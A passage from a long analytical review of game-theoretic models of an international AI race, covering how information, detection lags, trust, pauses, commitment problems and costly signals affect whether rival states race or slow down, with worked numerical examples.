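The space race is their example of a small gap with public information. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority because it underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower sped up the Vanguard satellite project. A hurried launch failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958 on an army rocket instead of Vanguard.

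The American reaction fits the model, but the danger fits less well, because a rocket that explodes on its launch pad mainly harms the country that built it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky than other technology races. Treating Sputnik as public information and the missile gap as private also seems odd, since both involved the same kind of rocket.

The paper uses South Africa as its case of a small gap and private information. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, and then dismantled them. The paper calls the first one thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission weapons. No rival started a race in response, and other countries reacted only moderately because they didn't know how far South Africa had got.

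It is hard to see who would have raced South Africa if they had known about its programme. The two superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and South Africa's neighbours had no programmes of their own. The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and both superpowers pressed South Africa to call it off. The United States also cut off nuclear fuel because South Africa refused inspections. So the case shows that secrecy can protect a weak programme from interference, which differs from the claim in the model.

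The last case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Most members gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, an exchange that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that members accept this because everyone knows how far ahead the nuclear powers are, so racing would be pointless. They give Argentina and Brazil as examples of countries that could build a bomb but choose not to, and North Korea as a country whose enmity was high enough for it to try.

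But Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes while the gap was public knowledge, and they joined the treaty only in the 1990s. Inspections, alliances and the fear of sanctions also kept countries from building bombs. We therefore can't use the case to separate the effect of knowing the gap from the effect of everything else in the treaty.

In the South African and treaty cases, countries chose whether to race at all. The model leaves that choice out, because both states always compete and decide only how carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues also don't measure how careful any of the countries were. The four cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they are weak evidence for the effect of information on safety.

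### Followers that gamble

A wide and well-known gap is the safest situation in the models above. In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In their model, two states see each other's level of knowledge, which rises randomly over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

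Suppose that each time a follower deploys its best version, it has a 3 per cent chance of victory and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. The leader understands the technology better, so it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 13 per cent chance of victory and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If neither succeeds, they can try again. These disaster rates match one of the paper's illustrations, and the example ignores the small chance of learning more along the way.

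If only the leader deploys, the chance of disaster is 7 per cent. If the follower deploys too, each state is equally likely to end the race, and the chance of disaster rises to 43 per cent. The follower still prefers to deploy if its enmity is above 0.77, because staying out means almost certain defeat. If the follower caught up, both states could use the safer version, and the risk would fall back to 7 per cent.

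A follower would stay out if its enmity were lower or if it were too weak to have a real chance. In those cases a gap is at least as safe as a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous follower to a runner who can win only by cutting across the track, while a runner level with the leader can keep running.

This differs from the earlier results because a state that catches up in this model gains knowledge, which lets it reach the same performance more safely. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, evenly matched states are dangerous because each can get ahead by dropping precautions. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a state that catches up also learns how to control its systems. A state that steals a finished AI system gets the capability but may not learn much about how to make it safe.

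The same paper finds that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful version if using it causes disaster more than about 20 per cent of the time, but always use it if the figure is below about 17 per cent. Safety research that lowers the figure from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk. Sharing safety research could have this effect, although at high enmity states may already be using the dangerous version, in which case making it safer lowers the risk.

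### A pause under uncertainty

In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it is in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which removes its risk of disaster, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk if it wins. When both make the same choice, a stronger state with a lead of $\Delta$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in performance.

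Let $C$ be the harm from losing control of the technology, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Suppose the two states are level, the loser gets nothing and $\sigma = 0.1$. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when $C$ is above 1.6. If its rival races, it does better by pausing only when $C$ is above 8.9. Between those values, there is one equilibrium where both pause and another where both race, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

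A known gap makes a pause harder to agree on. If one state leads by 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the leader prefers to pause when $C$ is above 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower would race even against a paused leader unless $C$ were above 3.6. It has less to lose from a race it would probably lose anyway, and a paused leader is easier to overtake. So at $C = 2$, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, but two states with a gap of 0.2 could not.

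In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states always wins, so $\sigma$ measures luck and equals $1/m$. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. Real doubt about feasibility would add a chance that neither state succeeds. This would shrink the expected gains and losses from racing in the same proportion, so it would not change which choice is better unless research itself is expensive. Their result is better read as support for the idea that luck makes restraint easier.

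They assume that the states know the size of the gap between them. They expect uncertainty about the gap to make a pause stable in more cases, as the 2013 model suggests, but leave this for later work. For two states that hide their capabilities, this is the most important question. The numerical results above give only limited support to that expectation, because they concern how carefully states race, not whether they would agree to stop.

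### How decisive an AI race would be

Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where researchers don't know which approach will work, and high when researchers improve an existing technology by known steps.

The strongest reason to think $m$ is high is that language models have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more computing power and data. If that continues until transformative AI, the state with more chips will probably win, and a modest lead will greatly improve a state's chances. But if the last steps need a new idea, a smaller programme might find it first.

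The better-resourced side sometimes loses. Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and the company had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This suggests that resources are an unreliable guide to who wins, either because luck matters or because Google was more cautious about releasing its systems. In the model, luck would mean a low $m$, while caution would mean that Google had the higher $x$ and chose the higher $s$.

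Fast imitation is weaker evidence of low decisiveness than it looks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that roughly matched one OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. This suggests that the gap was small, but OpenAI still got there first. Followers repeatedly overtaking leaders would be stronger evidence.

A lead of a few months may mean little when the goal is ten years away, because there is time for many surprises, but it means much more when the goal is a year away. If so, $m$ rises as a race goes on, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think it did with the atomic bomb, and states gain most from agreeing early to slow down.

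States act on their beliefs about $m$, which may be wrong. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could make a race riskier than necessary. They cited a survey, published before ChatGPT, in which experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. That survey is now a poor guide to timing, but the warning doesn't depend on it. A government that wrongly believes a few weeks will decide the race will drop precautions to gain those weeks, and a rival that sees this has reason to do the same.

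## Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In most of the race models above, each side chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's papers *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rivals can watch each other over time.

The papers model firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to rival states, so here the two players are states and profit means whatever a state gets from its AI, such as income or influence.

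### How far two states go if they see everything

In *Racing to Ruin*, two states start at the same level of AI and develop it at the same speed until they stop, and a state that has stopped cannot start again. While either is still developing, both risk a disaster that would leave them with nothing. The hazard $\lambda$, the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced state's level of AI and never falls as that level rises. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps the benefits of the AI it has built.

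In the simplest version, a state's benefits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own AI advances and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Once the rival has stopped, continuing for another week raises all the state's future benefits by a week's growth at rate $\alpha$, but it adds a week's risk, at rate $\lambda$, of losing them all. So the state continues until $\lambda$ reaches $\alpha$.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each state sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past that point. Suppose both are still developing when $\lambda$ reaches $\alpha$. If one stops, the other sees this, has nothing to gain from going on alone, and stops too. Each state therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. The argument also works with more than two competitors.

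Even when the states see everything, they still do not reach the outcome they would choose together. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 a year, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every year. The race then ends after 3.3 years, with a 48 per cent chance of disaster by that time. If the states could commit to a joint date, they would stop after 2.3 years, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Progress by both is worth only $\alpha - \beta$ to each, so a joint stop makes sense once the hazard reaches 0.25. But if one state stopped alone at that point, its rival would carry on for another year and take the lead.

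Development always goes at least as far as a state would take it if its rival had never started. In this example, that floor equals the ceiling, so every equilibrium ends at 3.3 years. The floor and ceiling differ if a rival's progress makes a state's own progress more valuable, and the two states may then stop at different times.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a state learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped. News arrives at rate $\omega$, so the average lag is $1/\omega$. The news is always true, but until it arrives the state can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

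If one state stops first, its rival pulls ahead until it learns of the stop, and the disaster can still strike in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard of 1, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a discount rate of $r = 0.1$ for future benefits. The hazard exceeds $\alpha$ from the start, so two states that saw everything would stop at once.

In multiples of a state's current benefits, stopping together is worth $1/r = 10$. Racing forever is worth $1/(r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta) = 1.18$. Stopping alone while the rival never finds out is worth $1/(r + \lambda + \beta) = 0.74$. The value of stopping first, when the rival will also stop once it hears, lies between the last figure and the first:

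$$0.74 + \frac{\omega}{\omega + 1.35}\,(10 - 0.74).$$

This is more than 1.18 only if $\omega$ is above $1/15$. If news arrives more slowly than that, endless racing is self-enforcing, because each state expects the other to race until it hears something, and so neither gains by stopping first. The disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

At a rate of $1/15$, the average lag is 15 units of time, while a race leads to disaster after one unit on average, so the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. Even that chance is enough, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. The general threshold is $r\alpha/(\lambda - \alpha + \beta)$, which rises if states are less patient or the race is less dangerous. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the news must have a 42 per cent chance of arriving before the disaster.

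Below the threshold, endless racing is the worst equilibrium, but both states stopping at once is also an equilibrium, because a state that is sure its rival is stopping has no reason to continue alone.

Faster news rules out endless racing but tempts each state to stop second, because the state that stops second gains ground for as long as the lag lasts. In the example, this advantage is worth about as much as each state loses if both race on for one average lag, so neither has reason to wait long for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most proportional to $1/\omega$. The bound is loose. With the numbers above, it applies only if the average lag is below about $1/18$ of a time unit, and at a lag of $1/100$ it still allows an expected overshoot of 0.18.

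### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

So far, each state has been certain that its rival would respond rationally to news of a stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each state may instead be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. This could be a government that thinks the danger is imaginary or would rather risk disaster than come second. Trust in this model is the probability a state assigns to its rival being rational.

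Rational states can both stop on a known date, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out. With a known date, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting protects a state from falling behind if its rival is crazy, but does a lot of harm if the rival is rational, because both states are then in danger for longer. A state that stops first gives up this protection and has to hope that a rational rival finds out in time.

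Trust therefore has three zones. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of 2, they are as follows.

- If trust is below 8.7 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational states may stop at once or race forever. Neither will stop first, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17.4 per cent, stopping first pays if the rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational states may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50 per cent trust its probability is at most 4.4 per cent.

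Faster detection helps only at some levels of trust. The next table shows the value of each course of action to a state that thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average lag | Stop on the known date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first, rival waits | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

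Fudenberg and Koh find that, at this level of trust, early stopping fails once the average lag drops below about 2.3 and returns once it drops below about 0.56. At a lag of 4, waiting for confirmation takes so long that each state would rather stop on the known date. At a lag of 2, waiting is slightly better than stopping on the date, but stopping first is worse than racing, so both states race forever. At a lag of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing, so one state can stop and let the other follow.

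With a detection lag of 0.5, the result allows up to a 90 per cent chance that two rational states race forever. Even with instant detection, the limit is still 30 per cent.

This suggests that slightly better monitoring between distrustful states could do harm, because it gives each of them a reason to wait. In this example, that happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. At higher levels of trust, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting becomes too tempting. The range depends on the assumptions, and with the hazard of 0.6 and discount rate of 0.3 used above, it is about 57 to 70 per cent, which is more plausible for two governments that are already negotiating.

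Detection cannot fully replace trust either. Even if each state can see instantly when the other stops, every equilibrium is still a race to disaster when trust is below 4.7 per cent in the first example and below 27 per cent in the second.

### Slowing to the speed of safety work

Stopping development for good is an extreme choice, and governments would probably want to be able to resume. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each state can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety work advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Both states face a hazard whenever the more advanced state is ahead of safety work, and no danger otherwise. The hazard therefore continues during a pause until safety work catches up, whereas in the earlier model it ended when development stopped.

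Pacing here means that both states advance at speed $g$, level with safety work. Suppose the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leading state is ahead of safety work. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, no equilibrium in which states respond only to current positions keeps them pacing forever from a tie.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
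- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever the circumstances is not.

The cutoffs compare the hazard with the gain from extra speed. A state that races instead of pacing moves faster by $1-g$. If both states race, each one's benefits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, so racing is worth the risk when the hazard is below this amount, even if the rival also races. A state that slows down alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth, so when the hazard is above this amount, it is worthwhile for a leader to slow down for a while even if its rival always races. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety work, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would reduce the payoff from racing by the same amount.

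Fudenberg and Koh use $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and $r = 3$ in one of their illustrations. With these values the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.75 is in the middle region. All of these parameters are illustrative, not estimates for AI. Pacing forever is worth $1/(r - g(\alpha-\beta)) = 0.40$ times a state's current benefits, and racing forever is worth 0.36 times. Both states prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

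Faster safety work would make this much easier. If $g$ were 0.9, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, far below a hazard of 0.75. Safety work that moves nearly as fast as AI development leaves states little to gain by racing, so it can partly make up for poor monitoring.

Pacing is harder to start if one state is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it has caught up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead. In the worked case, a leader that is exactly level with safety work will slow down for the follower only if its lead is less than about 0.13, which is what it would gain by racing for about a quarter of a time unit while its rival paced. With a larger lead, it would rather race forever. The leader must also believe that the follower will slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never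 does gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing all along.

### The critical lag

These results assume that each state sees the other's progress immediately. To model secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each state's new systems stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time $L$, until the state deploys them. The systems start to bring benefits and cause danger at deployment.

The two states can pace if each follows a simple rule: pace as long as everything it sees is consistent with the rival pacing, and otherwise race forever. Suppose one state cheats by racing. For the first $L$ units of time its rival knows nothing and keeps pacing. After that both race at full speed, so the cheat keeps a lead of $L(1-g)$ until disaster strikes. In the worked case, cheating is worth

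$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-2.25L}}{2.25} + \frac{e^{-2.25L}}{2.75} \approx 0.444 - 0.081\,e^{-2.25L}.$$

The first term is what the cheat gets while its rival is still pacing. The cheat's benefits grow at 1.5 during this time, because its own progress adds 2 and its rival's slower progress subtracts 0.5. The denominator is the discount rate plus the hazard minus this growth rate, or 3 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 2.25. The second term covers the time after the rival starts racing, when the cheat's benefits grow at 1, which gives 2.75.

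Cheating is worth 0.36, the same as racing from the start, if the rival would notice immediately, and 0.444 if it would never notice. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the states can pace only if $B(L)$, the value of cheating when the rival takes time $L$ to notice, is at most 0.40. The two values are equal when $e^{-2.25L} = 0.55$, so the critical lag $L^*$ is about 0.27 time units. Pacing holds at a lag of 0.1, where cheating is worth 0.38, but fails at 0.5, where cheating is worth 0.42.

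The states can pace with slower detection when a race would be more dangerous, because a state that cheats also faces the danger of the race it starts. The critical lag is only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, but 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough, and from 1 upwards the states can pace at any lag. More patient states can also pace with slower detection. If the discount rate were 1.5 instead of 3, the critical lag at a hazard of 0.75 would be 0.63.

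The model's time unit has no fixed length, but one can convert it to years by assuming how dangerous the race is. If a hazard of 0.75 per unit stands for a 10 per cent chance of disaster in a year, a unit is about seven years and the critical lag is nearly two years. If it stands for a 50 per cent chance in a year, the critical lag is about three and a half months. The lag is shorter in the second case because the conversion also speeds up everything else, including the gains from cheating, so this is consistent with the result that danger allows slower detection. Both conversions also make the states very impatient, with discount rates of at least 40 per cent a year, so a real government might tolerate longer lags.

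Even immediate detection doesn't guarantee a slowdown. Both states racing is an equilibrium no matter how quickly each can detect a change in the other's pace, because a state that slows down alone doesn't make the world any safer. The danger to both depends on whichever state is furthest ahead of safety work, which would then be the rival that is still racing.

The detection lag has a different effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where two rational states can always stop together and quick detection only rules out endless racing. The two cases differ in how the hazard compares with the gain from racing alone. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, a state whose rival has stopped gains 0.5 by continuing but faces a hazard of 1, so it has no reason to cheat. In the worked case, a state whose rival is pacing gains 1 from its extra speed and faces a hazard of 0.75, so it cheats unless its rival will catch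 it soon. Quick detection therefore matters most when the race is dangerous enough that both states want a slowdown but not dangerous enough to deter cheating.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how many months a state would have to respond if a rival secretly broke a pause. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause. If the follower secretly starts again, it catches up with the paused leader in 12 months. But both states' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. One that starts after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

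The less time a state has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, the pause stops being worth that cost once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them, so a detection lag that is short enough when a pause begins may be too long two years later.

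The two models differ on whether it helps for the states to be level. In Gan's model, a wide gap gives the leader more time to react, because both sides freeze where they are and the leader keeps its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a gap makes pacing harder, because the leader has to let the follower catch up. A state negotiating a slowdown would therefore have to settle whether the follower may catch up. A freeze is easier for the leader to accept and gives it more warning, but the follower has to accept staying behind.

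### Knowing a rival's level and seeing its conduct

All this seems to conflict with the earlier finding that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that two states that know they are tied take no precautions, whereas a tie is the best starting point for pacing.

In the 2013 model, states know each other's capability level but cannot respond to each other's precautions. Here they see whether the rival is speeding up or holding back, and they see it early enough to respond.

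If two level states with an enmity of 1 both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.50. If one secretly lowers its safety by 0.1, it wins for certain and expects 0.90, a gain of 0.40. But if its rival sees the cut and immediately makes the same one, each still wins half the time and expects 0.45, a loss of 0.05. An unseen cut is so tempting because the states know they are level, and seeing each other's conduct removes the temptation.

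In principle, then, two states could do best by showing each other what they are doing while keeping private how capable their AI systems are. An inspector might confirm that no large training run was under way without revealing how good the existing systems were. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator in the developer as one way to shorten the lag, though the evaluator would track internal progress and so reveal capability levels too.

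A state that knows its rival's starting level and sees every later step can work out the rival's current level, so it would be hard to see conduct for long without also learning the level. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the states know each other's starting levels, so the results don't show that seeing conduct is enough when states are unsure of each other's level. That uncertainty could matter a great deal. In the worked case, a leader with a secret lead of more than 0.13 would not want to slow down for its rival, and the rival would not know why the talks were failing.

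The more hopeful results also stop applying once a state is less than the detection lag away from its breakthrough, because its rival can't respond before the race is over. The race is then effectively a single choice, and the results of the 2013 model apply again. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a cheat gets a lead and higher benefits until disaster strikes, but it never wins outright. If a short burst of undetected racing could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the threat of racing later would not deter it. The states would need either a much shorter lag than $L^*$ or an agreement to stop well before either was that close to a breakthrough.

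### False alarms and attacks

In both models, a state never receives false news about its rival. Real monitoring would produce false alarms, and under the rule that sustains pacing, a single false alarm starts a permanent race.

Suppose that in the worked case both states receive a false alarm once per time unit on average, and the first one starts a permanent race. Pacing is then worth 0.39 instead of 0.40, and the critical lag drops from 0.27 to 0.19. The value changes so little only because the states discount the future heavily. A false alarm will eventually occur and lead to a race and a disaster. The states could agree to return to pacing after a limited period of racing, but this would weaken the punishment for cheating, so they would have to detect cheating even faster.

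A state could fake a stop by showing its rival an idle data centre while training its systems elsewhere. In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, a rational state would gain nothing from this, since it does not want to race alone. But a state that never meant to stop would gain, and its rival would have stopped for good.

The models also assume that a system is harmless and useless until its owner deploys it. But a state could use an undeployed AI system to speed up its own research, which would make secret racing more attractive, and the system could cause an accident before deployment, which would make secret racing less attractive. The two papers also differ on whether stopping ends the danger. Discussing possible extensions, Fudenberg and Koh note that if finished systems remain dangerous after everyone has stopped, a high but constant danger gives states no reason to stop, because stopping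 doesn't reduce it. States would stop only if further progress made the danger grow quickly enough. They also point out that the ceiling no longer holds if a state can resume after stopping, since rivals' threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but monitoring can also threaten a state's security. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can have this effect.

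States cannot attack in either of Fudenberg and Koh's models. A state that catches its rival cheating can only race, and racing never removes the lead the rival has built. Sabotage could remove it, so a credible threat of sabotage might let the states tolerate a longer lag in detecting cheating. But the threat would also make false alarms more dangerous, because a state might attack a rival that had kept to the agreement.

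The possibility of attack also changes why a leader would want others to see its restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a state shows that it has slowed down so that its rival will do the same. In Patell and Guest's signalling game, the leader does not slow down but tries to show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage against the follower, which must choose whether to attack before the leader gets one. The follower could not be sure of this from seeing how fast the leader is moving.

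## Hidden intentions and promises that cannot be kept

Even perfect monitoring would leave two obstacles to a deal. The leader may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal once it is further ahead, and the follower cannot see what the leader intends to do with its power.

### When power is about to shift

In the earlier example of a commitment problem, the follower's chance of winning a race fell from 0.45 to 0.10 in the two years after it shut down its programme. Powell gives a general condition for when such a fall ruins a deal. Let $p$ be the follower's chance of winning today and $\Delta$ the amount by which it will fall. Racing now is worth $p - c_F$ to the follower. After the fall, the leader could get $1 - (p - \Delta) - c_L$ by racing, so the most it can credibly promise the follower is $p - \Delta + c_L$. If both states are very patient, the follower refuses to sign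 when $p - c_F$ is larger than this promise, or

$$\Delta > c_F + c_L.$$

With the joint cost of 0.10 from the bargaining example, a deal can survive a fall of 0.06 in the follower's chance of winning, from 0.45 to 0.39. The leader would then give the follower up to 0.44 rather than race, which is more than the 0.40 the follower can get by racing today. But if the follower's chance falls by 0.35, the leader will give it at most 0.15, so the follower refuses the deal. Even a small fall doesn't guarantee a deal, because a leader facing a follower at 0.39 could try to bargain it down to 0.34, less than the 0.40 from racing today.

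Powell's version assumes that fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize, which suits a race whose main drawback is the risk of disaster. The condition becomes $\Delta(1-d) > d$. If $d$ is 0.10, a deal can survive a fall of at most 0.11. For a deal to survive a fall of 0.35, the race would have to carry a 26 per cent chance of disaster, and the leader would have to face the same danger if it broke its promise later.

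The leader could instead compensate the follower before power shifts. If the follower values each year's benefits 5 per cent less than the previous year's, it would have to receive the whole prize for almost seven years before its chance dropped to 0.10. This is why Powell stresses that shifts that cause wars are rapid as well as large. Advance compensation is harder with AI than with territory, because most of the benefits would arrive only after a breakthrough, when the leader no longer needs the deal.

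A first-strike advantage can ruin a deal in the same way, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, which is itself a shift in power. With $d = 0.10$, no split is safe if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 0.11 compared with being attacked. A cyber-attack on a rival's data centres might give an advantage that large.

Sharing technology also shifts power. Powell builds on Fearon's finding that a state will make one concession after another without fighting, as long as each changes the balance of power only slightly. If a single concession would shift the balance by more than 0.11, the state making it may fight instead. A smaller shift can also lead to war if the state demanding the concession dictates the terms. A leader could therefore share access to computing power in small steps more safely than it could hand over a finished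 model.

A government may also turn down a deal that would benefit its country. In another of Powell's models, the party in office takes most of the country's gains, and winning a war helps it stay in office. Suppose the leader has a 55 per cent chance of winning the race. Its government must leave a fifth of any gains to its opponents at home, and has a 50 per cent chance of keeping office under a deal. If winning the race would raise its chance of keeping office above about 67 per cent, no split satisfies both that government and the follower, so the states could race even if both knew all of this.

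### Learning that a rival is close

Proof of a rival's progress can make conflict more likely when power is about to shift. Suppose the leader offers the follower 0.45. If the leader is years from a breakthrough, it will keep its word, but if it is close to one, the follower will end up with 0.15 at best. Racing today is worth 0.40 to the follower either way, so it signs as long as it thinks the chance that the leader is close is below about 17 per cent. Proof that the leader is close would therefore lead the follower to race.

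A follower that sees a 10 per cent chance that the leader is close to a breakthrough signs the deal, but proof that the leader is close would make it race at once or attack. A follower that puts the chance at 30 per cent refuses to sign, but would accept the deal if it had proof that the leader is far from a breakthrough. If both states could always see the truth, the first follower would race 10 per cent of the time instead of never, and the second would race 30 per cent of the time instead of always. Openness therefore helps most when the follower is already suspicious.

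A leader that is far from a breakthrough would like to prove it, while one that is close would like to keep quiet. If proof is easy to give, the follower will take silence as a sign that the leader is close. But if proof would also reveal valuable methods, even a leader that is far from a breakthrough may stay silent.

Powell uses the Second World War to argue that information can affect when a war starts without being its underlying cause. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland and cancelled it within hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He attacked a week later, still hoping that Britain would stay out. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis that year if he had known that Britain would fight. But Hitler attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, after it had refused to settle,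 and Powell concludes that the two countries would have fought eventually. This evidence is imperfect, because Germany had just defeated France and Hitler may have been willing to risk more than he would have in 1939.

### A leader that may abuse its advantage

The largest shift in power would be a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader gained one, the follower would have almost no chance of winning a war, and the leader would lose very little by fighting. The follower would then get only what the leader chose to give it.

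Patell and Guest model a follower that doesn't know what the leader would choose. The leader is either restrained, with nothing to gain from violating the follower's sovereignty, or aggressive, with a gain of $V_D$ from doing so. Only the leader knows which type it is. The game has three steps:

1. The leader sends a signal of size $m$, which may be zero.
2. The follower sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side $c$ and ends the game.
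3. If the follower has not attacked, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and either exploits it or refrains.

If the follower does not attack, it loses its sovereignty, worth $V_B$, when the leader exploits its advantage, and nothing when the leader refrains. If it attacks, it loses $c$, which is less than $V_B$. Without a signal, the follower attacks when it thinks the chance that the leader is aggressive exceeds $c/V_B$. For example, if $V_B$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.2, it attacks when that chance is above 20 per cent.

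The leader's payoff depends on the kind of signal it sends. In the table, $V$ is $V_D$ for an aggressive leader and 0 for a restrained one.

| Kind of cost | Follower attacks | Leader exploits its advantage | Leader refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid now, whatever happens | $-c - m$ | $V - m$ | $-m$ |
| Instalment: paid later, whatever the leader does | $-c$ | $V - m$ | $-m$ |
| Tied hands: paid only for breaking the promise | $-c$ | $V - m$ | 0 |
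| Reducible: paid now, recovered by keeping the promise | $-c - m$ | $V - m$ | 0 |

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), a paper about threats, is the source of the distinction between sunk costs and tied hands. A government sinks costs when it pays for something in advance. It ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer later if it backs down, for example by making the public statements described earlier. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so makes war more likely.

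Sunk costs cannot reassure a follower in Patell and Guest's model. Suppose $V_D$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.2. A restrained leader will give up at most 0.2 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive leader will give up as much as 0.7 because peace also lets it exploit its advantage. The restrained leader will therefore refuse any sunk cost that the aggressive leader refuses. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

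Tied hands can work, but only by changing what an aggressive leader wants to do. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 0.5, even an aggressive leader keeps it. Both types make the promise, so the follower learns nothing about the leader's intentions, but it does not attack because either type would keep the promise. If the penalty is only 0.4, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits for its advantage and then gains 0.1 by breaking it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, similarly treats tied hands as a form of commitment and sunk costs as a form of signalling.

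Tied hands can reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader prefers being attacked to making the promise. Patell and Guest find that this is possible if the leader thinks leaving its advantage unused is at least as bad as being attacked, perhaps because the follower might catch up. In the example, the penalty for breaking the promise would also have to be at least 0.7. The follower would then know which type it faced and would attack every aggressive leader.

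Patell and Guest also consider what happens if a restrained leader can become aggressive, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it. They calculate that even a follower that completely trusts the present government attacks if the chance of this exceeds $c/V_B$, or 20 per cent in the example. But their calculation assumes that a newly aggressive government would exploit its advantage. It would not do so if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the gain. So the possibility of such a change weakens reassurance based on evidence of a government's good character much more than reassurance based on a large enough penalty.

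### What could reassure a follower

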